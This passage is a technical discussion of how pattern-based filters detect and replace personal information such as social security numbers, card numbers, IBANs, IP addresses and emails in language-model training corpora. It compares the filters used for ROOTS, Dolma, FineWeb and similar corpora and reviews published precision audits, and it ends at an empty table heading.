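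Ordinary software produces long digit strings in bulk, so large numbers of false matches are plausible. Python prints decimal fractions with up to 17 significant digits, so a single data file can contain thousands of strings like 0.4375928104829173. A pattern that doesn't check the preceding character would match the digits after the decimal point. Adding `(?<![\d.])` to the front of the pattern prevents these matches by rejecting any that follow a digit or a dot.

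The audit of C4 shows the same effect. Presidio, which applies the Luhn check, flagged 61,405 card numbers there, while the 2023 patterns, which don't apply it, flagged 344,771. Only 2.5% of a sample of Presidio's matches were real.

The same filter can do well on another corpus. If a set of chatbot conversations contained 1,000 real cards and 10,000 lookalikes, the filter would make 200 false matches and its precision would be 83%. A developer who tests a filter on customer messages and then runs it on source code will get much lower precision than in the test. Developers can accept low precision for cards because a leaked card number does more harm than a masked order number, although false matches also reduce model quality.

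### Social security numbers

A US social security number has nine digits: a three-digit area, a two-digit group and a four-digit serial number. It has no check digit, so a validator can only test whether the number falls in a range that the government never uses. The Social Security Administration's *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* lists those ranges: areas 000, 666 and 900 to 999, group 00, and serial 0000.

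The validity rules for social security numbers allow 898 of 1,000 area numbers, 99 of 100 group numbers and 9,999 of 10,000 serial numbers, so about 89% of random nine-digit strings pass. Even the dummy number 123-45-6789 passes. By comparison, one in fifty random 16-digit strings passes the checks for the two largest card networks.

Until June 2011, programs could validate social security numbers more strictly. The Social Security Administration allocated areas to particular states and published a list of the highest group it had reached in each area, so a program could reject numbers that had not been issued. The agency then began assigning numbers at random, partly to make it harder to reconstruct a person's number from public information, and stopped updating the list. A filter that still relies on the list would treat real numbers issued since then as invalid and leave them in the training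 data. Most of these numbers belong to children and recent immigrants.

The full 2023 pattern tested only some of the ranges:

`(?!000|.+0{4})(?:\d{9}|\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4})`

The first bracket is supposed to reject numbers that begin with 000 or end in 0000. But `.+` matches any run of characters, so the bracket also rejects a number if 0000 appears anywhere later on the same line. The pattern therefore finds nothing in "My SSN is 123-45-6789 and I owe $20000". Because the second bracket also accepts any nine consecutive digits, the pattern matches the first nine digits of most unspaced phone, card and order numbers. These matches probably make up a large part of the 61 million in the Pile.

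The digits carry little information, so the filter has to use the hyphens and the context. Requiring the 3-2-4 grouping, with no digit or hyphen on either side, excludes most lookalikes. For nine bare digits, a filter can require a phrase such as "SSN" or "social security" nearby. This requirement would miss a number in a table whose column heading is far away, but accepting every nine-digit string would be much worse. R&R's context rule works the other way, accepting a match unless it finds a suspicious word.

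### Bank accounts and other countries' identity numbers

The International Bank Account Number (IBAN), which banks in Europe and many other countries use, is far easier to check. It begins with a two-letter country code and two check digits, followed by the bank and account details. To verify GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, a standard example, a program takes these steps:

1. Move the first four characters to the end: WEST12345698765432GB82.
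2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35: 3214282912345698765432161182.
3. Divide by 97. The IBAN is valid if the remainder is 1, as it is here.

Only about one random string in 97 passes the IBAN checksum, and the letters at the start of an IBAN already exclude ordinary numbers. The 2023 regex for IBANs did not test the checksum, and it matched strings such as the "BN9780306406157" in "ISBN9780306406157". It flagged 53,806 strings in C4, while Presidio, which tests the checksum, flagged 4,777. In the audit, 7.5% of the regex's matches were real IBANs, compared with 98.5% of Presidio's.

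If 7.5% of the regex's matches were real, about 4,000 were real and 50,000 were false. The IBAN checksum, which about one in 97 random strings passes, would leave only about 500 of the false matches and raise precision to about 89%. Checking the country code and the length that each country uses would remove most of the remaining false matches. The regex also allows no spaces, so it misses IBANs printed in groups of four, as banks print them.

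National identity numbers fall between these extremes. Canada's social insurance number has nine digits, like the American social security number, but the last is a Luhn check digit. China's resident identity number has 18 characters, including the holder's eight-digit date of birth and a check character. Only about 37,000 of the 100 million possible eight-digit strings are dates in the past century, so a filter that checks the date can reject nearly all random strings. The table gives the share of random strings of the right shape that pass each validator.

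| Number | Shape | Validator | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US social security | 9 digits | Excluded ranges | 89% |
| North American phone | 10 digits | Area code and exchange | 38% |
| Canadian social insurance | 9 digits | Luhn | 10% |
| Visa or Mastercard | 16 digits | Prefix and Luhn | 2% |
| IBAN | Letters and digits | Remainder on division by 97 | 1% |
| Chinese resident identity | 18 digits | Date of birth and check character | 0.003% |

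A filter for a multilingual corpus could remove Chinese identity numbers with few errors. Most published filters were written for English text and don't cover these numbers. Subramani and colleagues say that both their own patterns and Presidio need adapting to each country and language.

### IP addresses and version numbers

An IP address identifies a device on a network, and on a home connection it can point to a household. The older and more common form, IPv4, consists of four numbers from 0 to 255 with dots between them. A regex can't compare sizes, so the patterns in WIMBD, SantaCoder and R&R list the possibilities for each number:

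```
25[0-5]             250 to 255
2[0-4][0-9]         200 to 249
[01]?[0-9][0-9]?    0 to 199
```

This range check does little to prevent false matches, because software version numbers and section numbers can also have four parts, which rarely exceed 255. Elazar and colleagues' examples of false matches that pass the check include versions of a Minecraft add-on (1.6.1.9), an Android game (3.8.10.1) and an Oracle product (12.2.1.1), a section of the JavaScript standard (8.6.2.2) and a clause of New Jersey's administrative code (11.5.6.1). The annotators may have mislabeled another example, 86.146.46.88 from a Wikipedia discussion. It looks like a genuine address, since Wikipedia long identified unregistered editors by their IP addresses.

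R&R uses the same 22 context terms for IP addresses as for phone numbers. The list doesn't include "version", "release" or "section", which would catch several of these examples. That may be one reason R&R did not improve significantly on WIMBD for IP addresses.

Ben Allal and colleagues designed SantaCoder's rules for source code, where version numbers are common. Their filter ignores any IP address made of four single digits, unless "dns" or "server" occurs within 100 characters. This rule barely lowers recall, because only 10,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses have that form. The filter would ignore 1.6.1.9 and 8.6.2.2 but still treat 3.8.10.1, 12.2.1.1 and 11.5.6.1 as IP addresses, because each has a two-digit part.

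The filter also leaves two kinds of real IP address in the text: private addresses, such as those that begin with 10 or 192.168, and the addresses of 14 well-known public servers, such as Google's 8.8.8.8. Private addresses work only inside a local network, and millions of networks reuse them. Neither kind identifies a person, and replacing them could damage working code.

IPv6 addresses, the newer form, have eight groups of up to four characters (0–9 or a–f), separated by colons. A double colon stands for a run of zeros, so `::` alone is a valid address made entirely of zeros. R&R's IPv6 pattern accepts it if there is whitespace on both sides. Haskell and Fortran both use `::` that way, as in `add :: Int -> Int` and `integer :: n`, so the pattern would flag ordinary lines of code. Subramani and colleagues found in 2023 that Presidio often labelled a single colon as an IP address, perhaps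 because of a similar pattern. Requiring at least one digit or letter in the match would remove these errors and miss only the all-zeros address `::`.

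## What replaces a match, and what documented pipelines do

Once a match has passed the validator and the context rules, the developer has to decide what replaces it. The choice matters because the model learns to write the replacement text. The table applies the main choices to one line of text: "Mail ana@example.org. If ana@example.org bounces, mail leo@example.net."

| Choice | What the model trains on |
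|---|---|
| Delete the match | Mail . If  bounces, mail . |
| Typed placeholder | Mail [EMAIL]. If [EMAIL] bounces, mail [EMAIL]. |
| Fixed dummy value | Mail email@example.com. If email@example.com bounces, mail email@example.com. |
| Random substitute | Mail k3v9q@example.com. If t7xwa@example.com bounces, mail p2dme@example.com. |
| Consistent pseudonym | Mail [EMAIL_1]. If [EMAIL_1] bounces, mail [EMAIL_2]. |
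| Drop the document | Nothing from this page |
| Drop the site | Nothing from any page of the site |

Only the consistent pseudonym keeps the point of the line, which is that Leo's address is a different one.

### Deletion and typed placeholders

Deletion reveals the least, because it removes the type of the information along with its value. It also leaves broken sentences, and a model trained on many of them would learn to write them. NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training corpora, deletes by default. The example in NVIDIA's *PII Identification and Removal* turns a sentence with a name and an email address into "My name is  and my email is ". The open-source Data Prep Kit writes a placeholder unless the user asks for deletion, according to its *pii redactor* page. In *Dolma*'s experiments, choosing deletion or placeholders made no difference to model performance, but the filter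 changed very few documents.

A typed placeholder such as "[EMAIL]" keeps the sentence grammatical and shows what kind of information was removed. It also lets an auditor find every replacement in the finished corpus, which is impossible after deletion. However, the model learns to write the placeholder, so a user who asks for a company's email address may get "[EMAIL]" as the answer.

If a placeholder is a single entry in the model's vocabulary, a developer can stop the model from writing it by setting that entry's probability to zero during generation. Dolma's developers add their placeholders to the vocabulary of models they train on the corpus. BLOOM's developers kept 200 vocabulary entries spare, with placeholders for private information as one possible use. A model that can't write the placeholder still has to write something, though, and may invent an address instead.

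A placeholder can be ambiguous if its format also appears in other text. NeMo Curator writes the type in double curly braces, as in `{{PERSON}}`, but many web templates use the same braces for variables, so a model trained on both can't always distinguish a masked name from a template variable. Dolma puts the type between triple vertical bars, which rarely occur elsewhere.

### Dummy values and random substitutes

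A fixed dummy value looks like ordinary text, so the model never learns an odd-looking tag. FineWeb, a corpus of English web pages from the AI company Hugging Face, uses this method. Its dataset card, *FineWeb*, listed two dummy email addresses as of July 2025, email@example.com and firstname.lastname@example.org. The body that manages internet domains reserves example.com and example.org for documentation, so nobody can register them, and a model that repeats either address exposes no one.

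The same two dummy addresses occur many times in FineWeb. C4 has 172 billion tokens, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), and FineWeb has 18.5 trillion. If email addresses are as common in FineWeb as in C4, FineWeb would contain about 800 million replaced addresses. A model trained on it would be likely to produce a dummy address wherever a page seems to call for an email address.

Readers can also mistake a dummy address for one the filter missed. In the Hugging Face discussion *is this published dataset finished PII process too*, kimcando (2024) cited email@example.com in the data as evidence that the filter had not run. A member of the FineWeb team explained that the filter had put it there. The same user had also found JASON@JEEPWORLD.COM, a business address that the filter did miss because its pattern accepted only lower-case letters. The team member promised to correct the code.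 According to the dataset's changelog, Hugging Face later reprocessed 11 web snapshots because of a deduplication bug, but the changelog lists no new run of the email filter, so addresses in capitals probably remain in the older snapshots.

Dummy IP addresses are harder to choose. When Hugging Face built the corpus, it picked six public addresses that did not answer a ping (a test message). Many machines ignore pings, so an address that doesn't answer may still be in use, and a network can assign an unused one to somebody later. If a model copies one of the six into a configuration file, the program may try to contact a stranger's machine. Private addresses avoid this, as do the blocks that internet standards reserve for documentation, such as 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255.

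With random substitutes, such as the example.com addresses that Ben Allal and colleagues use for SantaCoder, the model learns the general form of an address instead of one particular string. Random substitutes cause trouble if the program draws a new one at each occurrence. Suppose a test file contains these two lines:

```
user = create_user("ana@example.org")
assert user.email == "ana@example.org"
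```

If a program replaces two occurrences of the same address with separate random substitutes, a test that expects them to match will fail. The program can avoid this by storing the substitute it used for each address in a file and reusing it within that file.

Realistic substitutes can hide the filter's mistakes, a privacy advantage that no other replacement has. If a corpus mixes real and invented addresses that look alike, a reader can't tell which ones the filter missed. SantaCoder's substitutes don't provide this advantage because they all end in example.com, so an address at any other domain is probably real. Substitutes with ordinary domains would hide the misses better, but some would be someone's real address.

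### Pseudonyms, hashes and partial masks

Yashwant and colleagues use consistent placeholders so that a model can still tell people apart after redaction. This is most useful in text involving several people, such as a forum thread or a complaint about a neighbour. It also links the details about each person under one label. If [PERSON_1] is a vet in one sentence and lives in Harlow Creek in another, a reader can combine the two.

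The risk grows with the amount of text in which a person keeps the same label. If numbering restarts in each document, the labels link only the facts in that document. A pseudonym that stays the same across a corpus links everything a person wrote, and the developer has to keep a table of names and pseudonyms, which is itself personal information.

Hashing gives consistent pseudonyms without a table. A hash function turns any string into a fixed-length string that looks random, and the same input always gives the same output. NeMo Curator offers three hash functions. Hashes protect phone numbers badly, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for the same hash. By the rules in the previous section, North America has about 3.8 billion possible phone numbers (481 area codes × 792 exchanges × 10,000 line numbers), and one good graphics card can hash them all in about a second.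 Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but the only hashing option NVIDIA lists is the choice of function.

NeMo Curator can also mask only some of the characters in a match. If the last four digits of a phone number stay visible, about 381,000 numbers are possible. If the text also names the person's town, which usually reveals the area code, about 792 remain.

### Dropping the document or the site

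Dolma's developers drop web documents with six or more matches because they reason that pages full of phone numbers and email addresses are more likely to disclose other kinds of personal information. This is sound for a staff directory, where masking the numbers would leave the names, job titles and offices. But the threshold ignores document length, so a two-line page with five matches stays in the corpus while a 300-page report with six is removed. False matches also count, so a page with six order numbers can be removed even if it contains no personal information.

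Ben Allal and colleagues' figures for source code suggest how much such a threshold would remove. Their pipeline found emails, IP addresses or secret keys in 1.2 million of 15.1 million Python files. The median file among these had one match, but at least one in twenty had six or more, so Dolma's rule would remove some 60,000 files. About one in a thousand had at least 135 matches. Some of the files with very many matches held email addresses in a kind of database, which is a good reason to drop them. Others held long encoded strings that the program had split up and mistaken for many keys.

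Dropping whole sites requires no patterns, and it removes names and home addresses that patterns can't find. It suits sites such as people-search directories, which exist to publish personal information. Meta excluded certain sites with high volumes of personal information from Llama 2's training data but, as *Dolma*'s survey of earlier corpora notes, did not disclose which ones. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the list missed an obvious directory or included a useful forum.

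### ROOTS and Dolma

ROOTS is the 1.6-terabyte corpus that BigScience built to train BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter with four tags. EMAIL, USER (a social media handle) and IP_ADDRESS each cover one kind of identifier. KEY covers phone numbers, card numbers, hexadecimal strings and similar identifiers, but not years or simple numbers.

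Because the tag is so broad, the filter doesn't need to distinguish a ten-digit phone number from a ten-digit order number. The disadvantage is that phone numbers, bank card numbers and the fingerprints of software files are all replaced with the same tag in the training data. BigScience knew that some of its patterns produced false matches but ran them anyway because it judged the privacy risk to be high.

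BigScience ran the filter only on OSCAR, a web crawl that makes up 38% of the corpus. The rest, about a terabyte, was computer code and text from sources that volunteers had chosen and documented, and BigScience considered it less risky. Yet Laurençon and colleagues raise similar privacy concerns about WuDao, a Chinese web corpus in the unfiltered part, and call their removal of personal information "far from exhaustive".

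BigScience had planned a more ambitious approach using muliwai, a volunteer-built library with trained detectors for more than 100 languages. Muliwai finds names in a sentence, translates the sentence into another language, and checks whether the same words are still detected as names. BigScience did not use it on ROOTS because the corpus was too large, supercomputer time was limited, and nobody could fully assess how the changes would affect the text.

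Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) explain in *The ROOTS Search Tool* that BigScience ran its filter on OSCAR before training BLOOM, but that the stored dataset still contains the original text. Researchers who get access to it and train another model on it have to filter it again. The search tool therefore masks personal information in its results and shows at most 128 words of a document at a time. People can use it to look for their own names, which is the first step towards having a text removed, but BigScience's arrangements for governing the data ended with the project.

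A developer who stores the original text can start again with a better filter, but anyone who obtains the corpus also obtains the addresses in it. Dolma's developers publish their corpus openly and filter it before release to reduce that risk.

Dolma's filter looks only for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Its developers ran it on web pages, Reddit posts and code, which together make up 97% of the corpus's tokens. They did not run it on the academic papers, although papers often include an author's email address. They also removed any code file in which a separate tool found a password or secret key.

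Dana's message, after a ROOTS-style filter whose patterns recognise all the number formats, would look like this:

> I'm Dana Whitlock, the only vet in Harlow Creek. Mail [EMAIL] or dana [at] example.org, ring [KEY] or [KEY], card [KEY], order [KEY], [USER] on the forum.

And after a Dolma-style filter that uses the WIMBD patterns:

> I'm Dana Whitlock, the only vet in Harlow Creek. Mail [EMAIL_ADDRESS] or dana [at] example.org, ring [PHONE_NUMBER] or +44 20 7946 0958, card 4111 1111 1111 1111, order [PHONE_NUMBER], @danawhit on the forum.

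The Dolma-style filter finds three matches, so the document stays. It leaves in the card number, the London number and the handle, and it labels the order number as a phone number. The result depends on where Dana posted the message. On Reddit, a single match would remove it, and Dolma's developers also drop comments shorter than 500 characters, so its length would rule it out anyway. In ROOTS, the message would keep every detail if it came from a source outside OSCAR.

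### Source code

In source code, a replacement has to keep the program working. SantaCoder's filter replaces each public IP address with one of five random ones, so a program that expects an address still gets one. The filter left about 15% of the Python files with a match unchanged, because they contained only private addresses or those of well-known servers, which it ignores.

For its next model, BigCode replaced the patterns with a trained detector, which also finds names and passwords (*StarCoder*, 2023). The filter replaces names, emails, keys and passwords with tags in angle brackets that name the type of information removed. It replaces each IP address with one of five invented private addresses of the same type (IPv4 or IPv6). Treating IP addresses differently makes sense, because most code handles an email address as plain text but has to read an IP address as a number. The angle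 brackets are a weaker choice, since HTML tags look the same.

GitLab, which sells software-development tools, keeps SantaCoder's random email addresses but writes private IP addresses in place of public ones.

### FineWeb and the corpora that follow it

FineWeb's filter covers fewer types of personal information than those of ROOTS and Dolma. It replaces email addresses and public IP addresses but not phone numbers, because Hugging Face found that phone patterns produced too many false matches. Several later corpora and models have inherited that decision. *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus for minority languages, uses the same code and dummy values, and leaves phone numbers in for the same reason. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual version, which also masks only email and public IP addresses,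 so names and phone numbers may remain.

The table compares what the three filters would do to Dana's message, on the same assumptions as above.

| Detail | ROOTS-style | Dolma-style | FineWeb-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| dana_whitlock@example.org | Masked | Masked | Dummy |
| dana [at] example.org | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| (415) 555-0124 | Masked | Masked | Stays |
| +44 20 7946 0958 | Masked | Stays | Stays |
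| Card number | Masked | Stays | Stays |
| Order number | Masked | Masked as a phone number | Stays |
| @danawhit | Masked | Stays | Stays |
| Name, job and town | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The oldest of the three filters removes the most. Developers have since narrowed their filters, largely because broad patterns damage so much ordinary text, and the false matches in the previous section show that they had good reason. But neither of the two newer filters looks for card numbers, which are among the worst things to leave in a corpus.

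FineWeb's developers partly make up for this with a form people can use to request removal of their information. The form helps only those who know they are in the corpus, and removing a page does not change a model already trained on it.

*mOSCAR* (2024), which describes a multilingual corpus of text and images, by contrast includes patterns for card and passport numbers. Its passport pattern is `^[A-Z0-9]{6,15}$`. All five published patterns use `^` and `$`, which require a match to fill the whole string being tested. The patterns would therefore find almost nothing if the program tested whole documents. If it tested one word at a time, the passport pattern would match any word of six to fifteen capitals, such as WARNING. The phone pattern would match every five-digit number and dates such as 2024-06-15, and the email pattern would miss dana@example.co.uk. The code the developers ran may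 differ from the published patterns.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, returns to ROOTS's source-by-source approach. Its developers removed personal information from scientific papers, court decisions and web pages, but not from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a collection of digitised natural history books and journals. That exception makes sense if most of the works are old. A book from 1890 contains no email addresses, so a filter would have little to remove and could damage specimen numbers.

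Newer tools also offer alternatives to patterns. NeMo Curator looks for names and locations, which patterns alone can't find, and it can also use a large language model to find personal information. The standard prompt instructs the model to copy each piece of personal information exactly as it appears. In NVIDIA's 2025 guide, the default model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Running a model of that size over trillions of tokens would be very expensive, so this method fits smaller collections better. FineWeb and the text that *EngGPT2* takes from FineWeb-2 still rely on patterns.

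### User conversations

Inconsistent replacements within a conversation can teach a chatbot to change details the user gave it. Developers usually train a chatbot to predict the assistant's replies, with the user's messages as context. Suppose Dana asks for a letter with her email address at the bottom, and the assistant writes it. If the filter puts a different random address in each message, the model learns to write a different address from the one the user gave. If the filter uses the same fake address in both messages, the model learns to copy the user's address.

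Matching a value in one message but not in another does similar damage. The phone patterns of WIMBD and R&R miss a number that a user sends as a whole message, but they match the same number in the reply "I'll use 415-555-0124." The training example then contains a real number in the user's message and a placeholder in the assistant's. A developer can avoid both problems by searching the conversation as one text and giving each value one label throughout. Leaving the placeholders out of the training objective also helps, because the model then receives them as input but does not learn to produce them.

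Anthropic used a regex filter and manual review to mask personal information in its 2022 dataset of red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to make a chatbot produce harmful replies. The dataset has about 39,000 conversations, few enough for people to check much of the masking. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each have about a million. WildChat's developers used Presidio with their own additional rules, and published a hash of each user's IP address, which links one person's conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M replaces people's names with numbered labels such as NAME_1. These labels distinguish the people in a conversation, but a model trained on the chats may learn to call its user NAME_1.

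Companies that train on their customers' chats have published much less. QuillBot, which makes writing tools, includes user data in its training text. Its *Does the training data include personal or sensitive information* describes "automatic pseudonymization of certain sensitive fields" before training, but doesn't list the fields. QuillBot acknowledges that the text may still contain personal information.

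The large chatbot companies have been no more specific. OpenAI has told ChatGPT users that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumer chats unless users turned the setting off, and said that it used automated processes to "filter or obfuscate" sensitive data, which could describe almost any row of the table at the start of this section. Google has told Gemini users that it disconnects chats from their accounts before human reviewers read them, but this does not remove a phone number that a user typed into the chat. The chats that Meta's contract workers reviewed contained personal information, so any filter Meta uses had either not yet run on them or had missed it.

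In these statements, the companies don't say which types of information they look for, whether they find it with patterns or trained detectors, what they replace a match with, or how often the filter fails. A user in Dana's position can't tell whether her card number would reach the model. OpenAI lists eight categories for its detector, Privacy Filter, including account numbers, names, phone numbers and secrets. ChatGPT users can't tell from that list whether OpenAI runs the detector on their conversations before training.

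## How accurate the patterns are when audited

The chatbot companies don't publish how often their filters fail, but researchers have checked several published filters by hand. Most of these audits measure only precision, which ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the type of information and the corpus.

### Patterns and Presidio on C4

In 2023, Subramani and colleagues ran their patterns and Presidio over every document in C4 and the Pile. They then drew 200 C4 matches at random for each type of information and each method, 2,800 in all, and did the labelling themselves. They had no patterns for names or US bank account numbers, so the results for those come only from Presidio.

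They scored the matches in two ways. Detection accuracy measures how well a match lines up with a piece of personal information of any type. It is the number of characters that the match and the true string share, divided by the length of the span that covers both. A match on `whitlock@example.org` in Dana's address covers 20 of its 25 characters and scores 80%. Precision also takes the label into account, counting a match as correct if it has the right type and a detection accuracy of at least 50%.

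| Type | Patterns: detection accuracy | Patterns: precision | Presidio: detection accuracy | Presidio: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 98.3% | 74.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.9% | 67.5% | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| IP address | 49.8% | 38.5% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| IBAN | 15.2% | 7.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Card number | 11.9% | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.5% |
| Social security number | 24.7% | 0% | 46.3% | 0% |
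| Name | – | – | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| US bank account | – | – | 30.0% | 0.5% |

A method's detection accuracy is higher than its precision when it finds personal information but gives it the wrong label. If the social security pattern matches the first nine digits of the phone number 4155550124, its detection accuracy is 90%, but the match counts as an error for precision. Subramani and colleagues found many such errors among the social security, card and bank account matches. Wrong labels matter less for a filter that masks every match, because it still removes most of the phone number. But roughly three quarters of the social security pattern's matches were not personal information of any kind.

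Mislabelling explains the email result less well. Detection accuracy was 98.3%, so nearly every match covered personal information, yet supposedly only 74.5% of matches were email addresses. Hardly any other personal information has an @ followed by a domain. When Elazar and colleagues audited the looser WIMBD pattern on the same corpus, 99 of 100 email matches were correct. The 74.5% figure is therefore probably too low.

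None of the 200 sampled matches for social security numbers in C4 was real, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true share of up to about 1.5%. The pattern made 5.3 million matches, so as many as 80,000 could be real.

### The documents with the most matches

Subramani and colleagues also read the 100 C4 documents with the most matches, which had between 999 and 6,888 each.

| Documents | Contents |
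|---|---|
| 31 | Mobile phone numbers from various countries, with each person's full name and phone company |
| 8 | US voter records with names, addresses and voter identification numbers |
| 8 | IP addresses with the names of the companies that use them |
| 5 | Family trees with years of birth and death |
| 5 | Bank transactions with an account number but no name |
| 43 | False matches, such as lists of ISBNs, product numbers and map coordinates |

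They also came across a list of dead people's social security numbers with full names and locations, so C4 does contain real ones.

Masking would do little for the people in the voter records, because their names and addresses would remain. Dolma's rule of dropping any document with six or more matches works much better on these pages, and it would also remove the lists of ISBNs, which have little value as training data. But about 98% of the C4 documents with matches have six or fewer, and most have only one type of information. Most of the affected pages are therefore ordinary ones, where the result depends on how accurate the individual patterns are.

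### Estimating how much is real

Multiplying the number of matches by the precision gives an estimate of how much real personal information a method found. For card numbers in C4, the patterns made 344,771 matches at 0.5% precision, so about 1,700 were real. A filter that used these patterns to remove them would also replace about 343,000 other strings.

| Type | Pattern matches in C4 | Estimated real | Presidio matches in C4 | Estimated real |
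|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 8,707,343 | 6.5 million | 9,056,833 | 9.0 million |
| Phone number | 22,349,098 | 15.1 million | 19,592,273 | 18.7 million |
| IP address | 1,425,070 | 550,000 | 1,890,090 | 490,000 |
| IBAN | 53,806 | 4,000 | 4,777 | 4,700 |
| Card number | 344,771 | 1,700 | 61,405 | 1,500 |

The estimate of 1,700 cards is based on one correct match out of 200, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 9,500. Presidio's sample contained five real cards, which narrows its range to about 500 to 3,500. The two methods agree fairly well on cards, IBANs and IP addresses, which is somewhat reassuring, but both would miss card numbers in a format that neither recognises.

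### Why precision depends on the corpus

Elazar and colleagues audited one set of patterns on ten corpora, which shows how the corpus alone affects precision. They sampled 100,000 documents from each corpus and labelled up to 100 matches per type. The last column below combines their precision figures with their counts of matches and documents.

| Corpus | Contents | Email precision | Phone precision | IP precision | False phone matches per 100 documents |
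|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | Mostly web pages | 100% | 94% | 30% | 0.5 |
| C4 | Web pages | 99% | 92% | 56% | 0.5 |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 100% | 91% | 43% | 2.5 |
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 99% | 87% | 54% | 1.0 |
| mC4-en | Web pages | 92% | 66% | 44% | 53 |
| The Pile | Mixed | 43% | 65% | 48% | 9.7 |
| The Stack | Source code | 53% | 9% | 55% | 84 |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 94% | 7% | 0% | 0.6 |

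Lookalikes account for most of the differences in phone precision. By these estimates, C4 has about five real phone numbers per 100 documents and The Stack, which contains source code, has about eight. But The Stack has around 180 times as many false matches per document. The Pile falls in between because it mixes web pages with source code, research papers, patents and a large set of computer-generated mathematics problems. C4 contains only web pages, including pages that a reverse phone lookup site generated from a template, each with its own phone number.

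WIMBD's loose pattern for email addresses has 99% precision on C4 but 43% on the Pile. The Pile includes papers converted from LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use, and the conversion writes a citation as an @ followed by a label, as in `[@eiguren3]`. The pattern accepts some of these as email addresses. Precision for IP addresses is mediocre on every corpus, since version numbers, which can look like IP addresses, occur nearly everywhere.

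Hugging Face left phone numbers in FineWeb because of false matches, but in most web corpora about nine in ten of WIMBD's phone matches were real phone numbers. FineWeb's developers may have tested broader patterns, or their pages may be more like those in mC4-en, where false matches were more common. Still, the decision looks less clearly justified than it would for source code.

Some of these audits rest on very few matches. The published phone precision for S2ORC, a corpus of research papers, is 100% because the sample contained only one phone match, which was real. Multiplying that precision by the number of matches gives an estimate of 1.5 million phone numbers in the corpus. The match count also looks wrong, since 1.5 million matches across 11 million papers should have put about 13,000 in the sample.

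### Two audits of the Pile that disagree

Subramani, Ghate and Diab audited R&R and WIMBD by labelling 250 Pile matches for each of the seven detectors, 1,750 in total. R&R has four detectors (email addresses, IP addresses, and phone numbers with and without +1) and WIMBD has three. The matches came in equal numbers from five categories of text: academic, dialogue, internet, prose and miscellaneous.

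Of R&R's 1,000 matches, 483 were correct. The paper's other percentages imply that these were 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses, 61 phone numbers without +1 and 81 with it. The sample was drawn evenly across the four types, so R&R's precision was 86% for email addresses, 51% for IP addresses, 24% for phone numbers without +1 and 32% for those with it. WIMBD's precision for phone numbers was close to zero. R&R did better than WIMBD in 17 of the 20 combinations of type and category, and its lead was statistically significant for every type except IP addresses.

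The comparison lists WIMBD's precision on +1 numbers as 0%, but WIMBD's pattern can't match such numbers at all. Precision is undefined without any matches, so this is a failure of recall.

An even sample gives a small category as much weight as a large one. The R&R paper's expected counts for the whole Pile imply somewhat different precision figures, such as 77% for email addresses, probably because they weight each category by its number of matches. The table compares these figures with the estimates from Elazar and colleagues.

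| Type | WIMBD matches | Estimated real | R&R matches | Estimated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 46.2 million | 19.9 million | 16.4 million | 12.6 million |
| IP address | 8.5 million | 4.1 million | 7.8 million | 4.4 million |
| Phone number | 58.5 million | 38.0 million | 1.3 million | 278,000 |
| Phone number with +1 | None | None | 172,000 | 29,000 |

The two teams' estimates roughly agree for IP addresses and are within a factor of two for email addresses, but their estimates for phone numbers differ by a factor of 137. One team estimated WIMBD's precision on phone numbers in the Pile at 65%, and the other estimated it at near zero.

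Even sampling across the five categories can't explain the gap between the two papers' results. If WIMBD's precision averaged 2% across those categories, it could not exceed 10% in any one of them or in the Pile as a whole. Neither paper establishes the cause. Elazar and colleagues' 100 matches may have come from a few documents full of phone numbers. The R&R team may have run WIMBD's pattern without all of its checks, or the two teams may have judged ambiguous ten-digit strings differently.

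A rough check suggests that both estimates are wrong. The Pile's general web crawl portion has about 55 million documents, which would contain about three million phone numbers if they are as common there as in C4. WIMBD's estimate is about 13 times as high, which is hard to believe because the rest of the Pile is mostly papers, code and books. R&R's estimate is less than a tenth of three million. If that figure of three million is anywhere near right, R&R's rules discard most of the real phone numbers along with the false ones. R&R raised phone precision from near zero to about 0.3, but its audit couldn't show how many real numbers its rules discarded.

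### Why these audits can't measure recall

To estimate recall, the auditors would also have to read unflagged text, and for rare items they would have to read an impractical amount. C4 has about one real card number for every 210,000 documents, so finding a hundred would mean reading about 21 million randomly chosen documents.

Manual checking limits the audits that do take place. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes an audit of CommonPool, a web-scraped corpus of images and captions. Presidio flagged random strings of digits and letters as identity numbers and financial accounts, so the researchers had to inspect the matches by hand. They audited only 0.1% of the corpus, and they expect that they missed personal information in forms that detection tools don't recognise.

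Comparing two methods can set an upper limit on recall. Presidio found an estimated 18.7 million real phone numbers in C4, so C4 has at least about that many. The 2023 patterns found an estimated 15.1 million, so their recall was at most about 81%. It was probably lower, because Presidio must have missed some.

The overlap between the patterns and Presidio would be more informative about recall. If the patterns found 80% of the real numbers that Presidio found, their recall might be about 80%. This works only if the two methods miss different numbers. Presidio also uses patterns for structured strings, so both would often miss a number in an unusual format, and the estimate would be too high.

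### Samples that do give recall

To measure recall for SantaCoder's filter, Ben Allal and colleagues took 4,000 code files in 11 programming languages and kept 400 that were likely to contain personal information. Twelve BigCode volunteers labelled these files in full, one volunteer per file, and another BigCode member reviewed every label. The files contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses and 34 secret keys, the strings that programs use as passwords.

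| Type | In the sample | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
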